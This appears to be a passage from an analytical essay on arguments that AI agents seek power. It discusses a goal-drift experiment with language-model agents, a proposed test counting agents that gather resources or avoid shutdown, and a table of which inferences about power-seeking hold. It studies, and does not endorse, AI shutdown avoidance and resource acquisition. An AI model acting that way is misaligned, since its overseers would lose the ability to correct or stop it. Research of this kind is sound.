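*Technical Report* (2025) studies whether language-model agents drift away from their goals by changing the goal within a single simulated investment environment. An agent has a lasting goal, such as reducing emissions, but must first pursue a temporary one, such as making a profit. The environment fulfils the temporary goal at a fixed time, whatever the agent does. The researchers ensure that the agent finishes this phase with more than 95% of its portfolio in investments that serve the temporary goal, then check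 whether it recognises that it should switch back to the lasting one.

This tests whether an agent remembers and returns to its lasting goal. If it kept buying profitable investments, it would have failed to switch back. That wouldn't show that most goals make profit worth pursuing, because the instructions had told the agent to pursue profit.

A direct test would be to draw perhaps a hundred goals from a stated distribution, give each one to a copy of the same system in the same environment, and count how many copies gathered resources or avoided shutdown. If the true rate were one half, the chance of 67 or more of the 100 copies doing so would be less than one in a thousand, so a test of this size could distinguish a rate of two thirds from one half. The test would need a control in which the supposed means is useless, as a key is in the grid without a door. Otherwise we couldn't tell whether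 the agents collected keys because keys served their goals or would have collected them anyway.

Even then, the result would cover only goals from that distribution, which the experimenter gave the agents as instructions. To find out what goals training produces, one would have to train many agents and see how they behave in situations where different goals lead to different choices. *The Veto Variable* similarly regards power-seeking as proven or measured only for optimal policies, for learned goals under certain assumptions, and in small grid worlds. It leaves open whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

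### Which inferences are valid?

Some mistakes come from inferring "likely" from "more likely". In Gallow's example with three acts, the agent is more likely to choose the sure outcome than either alternative alone, but it will probably choose one of the alternatives. With only two options, the more likely one has a probability above one half, though it may be only slightly above.

| Inference | Valid? | What it lacks | Counterexample |
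|---|---|---|---|
| From one scenario to all scenarios | No | A proof that the differences between the scenarios don't matter | Always deferring is optimal in the original off-switch game, but not when the robot knows which code is modern and the human doesn't |
| From every member of a class to one agent in it | Yes | Nothing, provided the agent faces the theorem's decision problem and follows its decision rule | None |
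| From most goals to a likely goal | No | Evidence that agents acquire goals with probabilities that preserve the majority | Half of the agents have *a* as their favourite and the rest have random goals, so two thirds take *a* |
| From more likely to likely | Only if there are two options | A probability above one half | An act has a 38% chance of being the best of three |
| From useful to pursued | No | Evidence that the benefits outweigh the costs, the risks and the agent's other aims | Thorstad could use the money but won't rob a bank |
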